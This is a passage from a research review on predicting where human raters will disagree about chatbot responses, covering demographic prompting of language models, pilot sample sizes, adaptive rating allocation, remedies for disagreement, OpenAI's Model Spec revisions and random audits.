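Demographics may be most useful when ratings are hard to predict from the text alone. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) tested a model that relies mainly on the text and uses demographics to adjust uncertain predictions. The improvements came mostly on hate speech items that divided raters or left the text-only model uncertain. Demographics also helped more when training data was plentiful and the raters in the training and test sets had similar backgrounds. They would therefore probably add little for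 a developer using a few hundred ratings from one country to predict ratings in another.

### Asking a language model to answer as someone else

Demographic prompting requires no training. A developer asks a language model to judge a text as, for example, a Black woman would, and uses the answer to predict how that group would judge it. Several studies in 2026 found that these predictions are often poor.

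Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness of texts. They compared the probability a model gave to each of five ratings with the share of a group's members who chose it. One text was a comment that opposed laws restricting what women can do with their bodies:

| | Not offensive at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
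|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, answering as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama, answering as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, with no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The women disagreed sharply with each other, but Llama predicted with near certainty that a woman would find the comment inoffensive. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions scored 0.91 for the men and 0.67 for the women. Four people are too few to represent either group, but the example shows how a prompted model can predict a single opinion for a group whose members disagree.

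When the prompt included no rater profile, the models' judgements best matched those of White and college-educated raters. Adding profiles tended to move the judgements of instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The problem was worst for judgements of offensiveness, and profiles that combined two traits made it worse.

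Telling a model more about a rater doesn't reliably improve its predictions. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five open models with every combination of the available rater traits. Agreement with human raters usually peaked with one to three traits and fell when the prompt included them all. Prompting helped most with toxicity, where telling Mistral a rater's politics and LGBTQ status raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.28 to 0.32. On politeness, adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.35 to 0.25.

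The peak arises partly because eight traits form 56 possible sets of three but only one full set, so the best set of three has many more chances to score well by chance. A developer would also need human ratings to find the combination that works, which removes much of the appeal of prompting.

Unlike some other studies, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that models' error rates were similar across demographic groups in three datasets. None of its 21 tests showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. But the study reduced each rating to one of two options, which can hide differences that appear on a five-point scale.

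*AltRA-Test* (2026) found small differences on DICES-350. Four language models passed a test of whether they could stand in for human raters as a whole, but only one passed for all 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed for Latine raters, the only group that two of them failed for. Latine raters may share a view that the models miss, which would fit their high in-group agreement in the GRASP analysis.

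Occhipinti's and Kamruzzaman's teams tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and may imitate groups better, although Occhipinti's team found the same problem in the larger models it tested.

### Request types missing from the training data

An individual's past ratings best predict their future ones, followed by descriptions of their values based on those ratings. Demographics are the least useful, except on political opinions and perhaps other subjects closely tied to a demographic trait. But this ranking comes mostly from tests on new items of a familiar kind. A developer who wants a forecast for a new type of request needs to know whether the ranking still holds there.

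No published study seems to have left out an entire type of AI request during training and then predicted how raters would divide over it. Zhang and colleagues came close by ranking divisive prompts from another collection, but they checked the ranking by reading the prompts, not by collecting new ratings. Some tests also lack new raters. All the raters in the test data for *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for models of disagreement, had also appeared in the training data.

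The closest test comes from *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), which trained a model on the sentiment of tweets and tested it on blog posts about ageing. Information about raters, such as their age and where they grew up, greatly improved accuracy. However, Orlikowski and colleagues used tweet ratings from the same 1,481 people and found that demographics barely helped with new raters. If many of the people who rated the blog posts had also rated the tweets, this model too may have used their profiles to recognise them as individuals.

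Patterns learned from one kind of text may also not carry over to another. Maurer and colleagues found that older raters' offensiveness scores depended more on the number of hateful words in a comment than younger raters' scores did. A forecast could use this kind of link between trait and content, but such patterns varied considerably between datasets, even though all the datasets were about harmful language. The patterns are even less likely to hold for other topics, such as a parent's question about religion.

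Community Alignment could provide a proper test. Researchers could train a model on every request type except religion, have it predict the differences between countries on religious requests, and compare its predictions with the actual choices. They could then repeat this for sexuality, careers and technology. Forecasts from value surveys should be tested the same way. They need no ratings, so they may do better than past ratings at predicting differences on request types that nobody has rated yet, even if they do worse on familiar ones.

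## Using predictions to direct human oversight

Since no published model has been shown to forecast disagreement on an unfamiliar type of request, a developer shouldn't change a chatbot's behaviour because of a forecast alone. But a forecast can help the developer decide where to spend the first few thousand dollars on ratings. The developer would sort requests by type, use outside research to rank the types by expected disagreement, collect pilot ratings on the highest-ranked types, ask some raters again, and only then choose a remedy.

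### Choosing where to look

The PluriHarms raters disagreed most about requests that were neither plainly harmless nor plainly dangerous. After requests are sorted by subject, a category like "self-harm" should therefore be split further by how clearly each request points to harm. Noting who an answer could hurt also helps.

Requests about religion, sexuality and the few policies that divide local parties belong near the top of the list. So do requests that chatbots nearly always answer from the same side, because developers can't learn from existing ratings how people would react to the alternative. The developer should also include a few types of request that researchers expect to cause little disagreement between groups, such as requests for recipes. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether a ten-point gap between religious and secular raters is unusual.

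### Running the pilot

For the parent who wants to discuss "our beliefs on being gay", the pilot needs an affirming script, a traditional script and a template that leaves the belief blank, all similar in length and quality. Raters should choose between them, which removes the effect of some raters being more lenient than others, and then say whether any of the three is unacceptable. The raters should include religious and secular people from several countries, since research suggests these groups will differ. A few weeks later, the same raters should judge some of the items again with the responses in a different order.

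The developer could also ask raters to think about their own experience before they judge. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested this on harm ratings. Labels moved towards both ends of the scale, with the largest increase at "clearly harmful". The median session lasted 51 minutes instead of 44. Reflection may have helped people work out what they thought, or it may have pushed them towards extreme answers. If it helped, people who reflect first should be more consistent when they rate the same items again.

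### How many raters a pilot needs

Researchers often plan for 80% power and 5% significance. This means that a test will detect a real gap of the expected size four times out of five, and will report a gap that doesn't exist one time in 20. If shares p and q of two groups approve of a response, a standard approximation is:

raters per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| Approval in the two groups | Raters per group | Cost of one item at $1 per rating |
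|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7 | $14 |
| 70% and 30% | 21 | $42 |
| 60% and 40% | 94 | $188 |
| 55% and 45% | About 390 | About $780 |

The approximation is optimistic for very small groups. An exact test needs about 12 raters per group to detect the 80–20 split.

Ordinary gaps are small, so testing prompts one at a time is expensive. It also reveals little about the request type. Suppose religious and secular raters differ by an average of 20 points across a type, and the gap has a standard deviation of 20 points between prompts. With 94 raters per group on each prompt, a developer would need about nine prompts and 1,700 ratings to detect the average gap. With five raters per group, it would need 27 prompts but only 270 ratings.

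Pooling prompts like this requires consistent coding. If "response A" is the traditional answer on half the prompts and the secular answer on the other half, a real difference between the groups will average out to zero.

#### When the same people rate many prompts

The figure of 270 assumes that each rating comes from a different person. In practice one rater judges many prompts, and someone who likes traditional answers will tend to choose them repeatedly. If r is the correlation between two choices by the same person, the ratings contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

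ratings / [1 + (prompts per rater − 1) × r]

With r at 0.2, 20 religious raters who each judge 20 prompts provide 400 ratings, equivalent to only 83 independent ones. Adding prompts hardly helps, because 20 people cannot provide the equivalent of more than 100. To get the equivalent of 94 independent ratings, the developer needs at least 19 people in each group, however many prompts they judge.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem by simulating tests on real ratings. Each test compared an ideal stand-in for human raters with a version that had 30% of its answers scrambled. In a dataset of toxic comments, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored these batches, 500 ratings were enough to tell the two versions apart on seven of eight measures, but those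 measures needed 1,000 or 2,500 ratings when it kept the batches together. This is a two- to fivefold increase, though the range is approximate because the simulation tried no budget between 1,000 and 2,500 ratings.

This result also affects earlier advice from the same team. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) reported that three to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that a total of about 1,000 ratings can be enough. Their simulations treated a person's ratings of different items as independent, so 1,000 is probably too low for a panel whose members each judge many items. They also found that checking whether a model matches the majority vote mostly requires more items, while measuring the range of opinion requires more raters per item.

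Even so, a pilot would cost far less than the earlier figure of $900,000 for extra ratings everywhere. Collecting 270 ratings for each of 20 request types would cost $5,400, or $27,000 if dependence between ratings multiplied the cost by five.

### What adaptive allocation has saved

Zhang and Çöltekin suggest assigning more raters to items likely to divide people and fewer to items with a strong consensus. Several projects have tried adaptive schemes like this, using early ratings or AI scores to decide which items get the next ratings.

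A simple stopping rule saves the most labelling. For *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), people labelled AI-generated pictures of words with several meanings, such as "crane". Each picture started with three raters. If fewer than 70% agreed, more raters joined, up to nine, with a threshold of 60% for the last two. The 104,450 pictures needed 438,667 assignments. If each assignment was one label, that is about 4.2 labels per picture, less than half the number needed if nine raters labelled every picture. Raters never reached the required agreement on 9,496 pictures.

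This rule would be a poor way to look for disagreement. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the first three raters will all agree 25% of the time. Otherwise, the fourth rater has a 50% chance of joining the majority, which brings agreement to 75% and ends the process. The rule would therefore record a consensus after three or four ratings on 62.5% of evenly split questions. A developer interested in group differences could require several raters from each group before the process stops.

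More complex methods have produced smaller or less reliable gains. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested ways to estimate people's average preference from fewer ratings. Their simplest method grouped responses by an AI judge's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human ratings. Also using the scores to correct the average reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, about the same benefit as collecting a few per cent more ratings.

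Liu and colleagues also used paid pilots to decide which score groups needed more ratings. On preference data, this beat quotas based on AI scores alone in only one of eight tests. It worked better for checking whether cited evidence supported a chatbot's answer, where it reduced error for 17 of 19 systems. But the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

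Unequal quotas can increase error when the AI judge is confident about items people disagree on. This is a serious risk for value-laden requests because AI models tend to share a secular outlook. However, Liu and colleagues wanted to estimate averages, so their results don't show how well a pilot finds the types of request that groups disagree on.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured the value of extra ratings in three collections of conversations that people had labelled for emotion. The researchers predicted one person's label with and without the labels from two others. The second label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

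In a separate test, Wen and colleagues chose which parts of a conversation should receive an extra label to help predict labels for the next part. In two of the three collections, their method achieved 83% to 93% of the improvement possible with the same information. In the third, it did no better than spreading the labels evenly. They concluded that targeting helps only when it is possible to predict how useful an extra label will be. Surveys of people's values may make that possible for religion or sexuality, but probably not for most everyday requests.

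Which items are worth labeling also depends on the purpose. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) examines methods in which a model chooses the next items for people to label. Many of these methods assume that every item has one correct answer, so they may not distinguish questions that divide people from questions that people got wrong.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

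Once the pilot has found a split, the developer needs to work out what caused it before choosing a remedy.

| Sign in the pilot | Likely cause | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The split shrinks when the instructions or prompt become clearer | Ambiguity | Rewrite the instructions, or have the chatbot ask what the user means | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" |
| People repeat their choices, which follow length, format or tone | Taste | A user setting | A short or long soup recipe |
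| People repeat their choices and give moral or political reasons | Value conflict | An explicit policy decision | The parent's request |
| People make incompatible claims about what is true | Disputed facts | Review by experts | The safety of a vaccine |
| People change their choices even with clear instructions | Weak or absent preferences | More ratings if the average matters, otherwise none | Two near-identical summaries of a contract |

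Giving half the raters clearer instructions is a better test for ambiguity than collecting repeat ratings, which can miss it when two people each interpret "helpful" in their own way and stick to it. In one of the political science tasks, clearer instructions more than doubled agreement between coders.

Some requests need more than one remedy. Medical experts can say what is known about a vaccine's side effects, but they have no special authority on whether a state should make the vaccine compulsory. If a response covers both, the developer should ask the experts about the side effects and treat the question of compulsory vaccination as a value conflict.

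User settings also have limits, because some preferences affect other people. Users can choose whether to get bullet points without affecting anyone else, but a setting that permits instructions for tracking a partner's phone would satisfy the user and harm the partner.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a structure that can accommodate these differences. Users and app developers can't override certain rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb. Other rules are defaults. A chatbot can adjust its tone and style to the context without being told, but it should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only after an explicit instruction. OpenAI also argues that a model won't learn how to make ethical trade-offs just by becoming more intelligent, so people still need written rules they can debate.

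Writing a policy for the parent's request means deciding what the chatbot should do about the disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three possible aims:

- **Cover the range of views people hold.** The chatbot would offer both an affirming and a traditional script.
- **Follow a perspective the user specifies.** It would ask what the family believes, then help the parent express that.
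- **Reproduce how common each view is.** If 55% of raters prefer the affirming script, 55% of parents would receive it.

The third aim suits a model that simulates a survey, but it is hard to defend here because what each parent heard would depend on chance. Choosing between the other two is still a value judgement. Following the parent's belief also needs a limit, for example when the parent wants to frighten or humiliate the child.

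### How OpenAI revised its Model Spec

After collecting people's preferences and before changing a rule, developers can look for places where the two conflict. OpenAI's collective alignment project of August 2025 did this by using rankings from around 1,000 people to look for places where the crowd disagreed with the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political, sexual or conspiracy-related content. OpenAI had already used pilot studies with a similar number of people to inform an earlier version of the Model Spec, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

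OpenAI used two methods to turn the largest gaps into proposed rules. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes. The ranking model then applied each new wording to test whether its rankings matched participants' choices more often. In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot in one conversation to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. But a researcher can't read the reasons as closely when there are many more participants.

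The proposals then went through internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants couldn't see. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) sets out three of OpenAI's decisions:

| Subject | What participants wanted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Adopted: the rule now says that it applies whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign |
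| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | More freedom | Declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Permission | Deferred until OpenAI had done more research and product work on safeguards |

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of the three decisions. The two larger requests did not become rules, and the adopted change was mainly a clarification. The old wording already allowed general persuasive content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group, and the new wording kept that restriction.

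OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on tailored political content. A participant who sees one message written for one voter can't judge the effect of a million such messages. OpenAI also said that participants had judged responses without weighing competing principles, such as allowing erotica and keeping children safe. Still, a company that decides which public preferences to accept can easily reject the inconvenient ones. Publishing the rejected proposals and the reasons makes such decisions easier to spot, but OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

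The project also did not address what to do when raters are divided, because it concentrated on preferences that participants shared. Earlier work suggests that people who disagree about the best response may still agree on a rule for writing one. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team OpenAI funded developed guidelines with Americans on subjects including vaccine information, and that every guideline had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

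### Stereotypes, majorities and false consensus

Using group data to direct oversight can encourage stereotyping. If a pilot finds that religious raters prefer the traditional script, a developer might give that script to every user who mentions church. This would fail the many religious parents who want to affirm a gay child, and predictions from demographic profiles are often wrong. The developer should use group data to decide whom to ask, but shouldn't use it to decide what to tell an individual user.

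A developer could also group raters by how they judge instead of who they are. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clustered raters who tended to agree with each other. Models trained on these clusters performed better than models trained on majority votes or on each rater separately. After clustering the pilot's raters, a developer could check whether the clusters match religion, party or any other trait it recorded. It should cluster raters by which responses they choose rather than by the scores they give, because clusters based on scores may only separate strict raters from lenient ones.

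Ignoring groups would hide other mistakes. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer the same option. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second gets the overall average of 50% right but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. However, dividing people into ever smaller groups leaves too few raters in each and can lead to unsupported claims about their members.

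Majority votes are a particular problem when a response could harm a minority. Black raters were about twice as likely as White raters to call the DICES exchange about a "lynching tree" unsafe. If one in seven members of a panel were Black and everyone else answered as the White raters did, 41% of the panel would call it unsafe. Even if every Black member called it unsafe, the total would be only 45%, so the majority would still call the exchange safe.

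A developer could instead send a response for review whenever most members of an affected group object to it. But both sides of a value conflict may claim to be the affected group. Some religious parents would say that an answer affirming homosexuality undermines their family, and gay raters that a traditional answer harms children like them. The developer would have to explain whose objections trigger a review and what evidence of harm is needed. Reviewers should also be free to reject an objection.

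Raters can also broadly agree and be wrong, especially about facts. PRISM participants, for example, sometimes chose the answer with the most factual mistakes. A procedure that selects answers for expert review only by disagreement would miss such answers if most raters liked them.

### A random audit

Collecting extra ratings only where a forecast predicts disagreement can also make the forecast look better than it is. A developer that collects them only on religion and politics can find disagreement only on those topics. For example, little in the research on moral values suggested that raters' reactions to child-harm prompts would vary with race and sexual orientation, so a list of topics based on that research could have missed those prompts.

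To check for such surprises, the developer should set aside part of the budget for prompts drawn at random from all requests, regardless of the forecast. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one prompt from a type that makes up 1% of requests. The developer should pair each prompt with the chatbot's usual response and a contrasting one. Rare but dangerous requests need a separate sample, because 300 random prompts could easily contain none.

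With 12 raters from each of two groups, the audit would take 7,200 ratings. It should find about four-fifths of the prompts on which the groups split 80–20, but it could also produce up to 15 false alarms. Retesting the flagged prompts with new raters would leave fewer than one false alarm on average. Some raters should also judge the same prompts twice to show whether a split is stable, because a stable split that matches no recorded trait may point to a trait the developer hadn't considered. Experts should check a few of the answers that everyone liked.

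The developer can also use the audit to estimate how much the forecast misses. If the audit confirms 12 sharp splits and nine are on request types the forecast ranked highly, targeting would have caught 75% of them. With only 12 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, so the developer would need to combine several audits before reducing the random sample.
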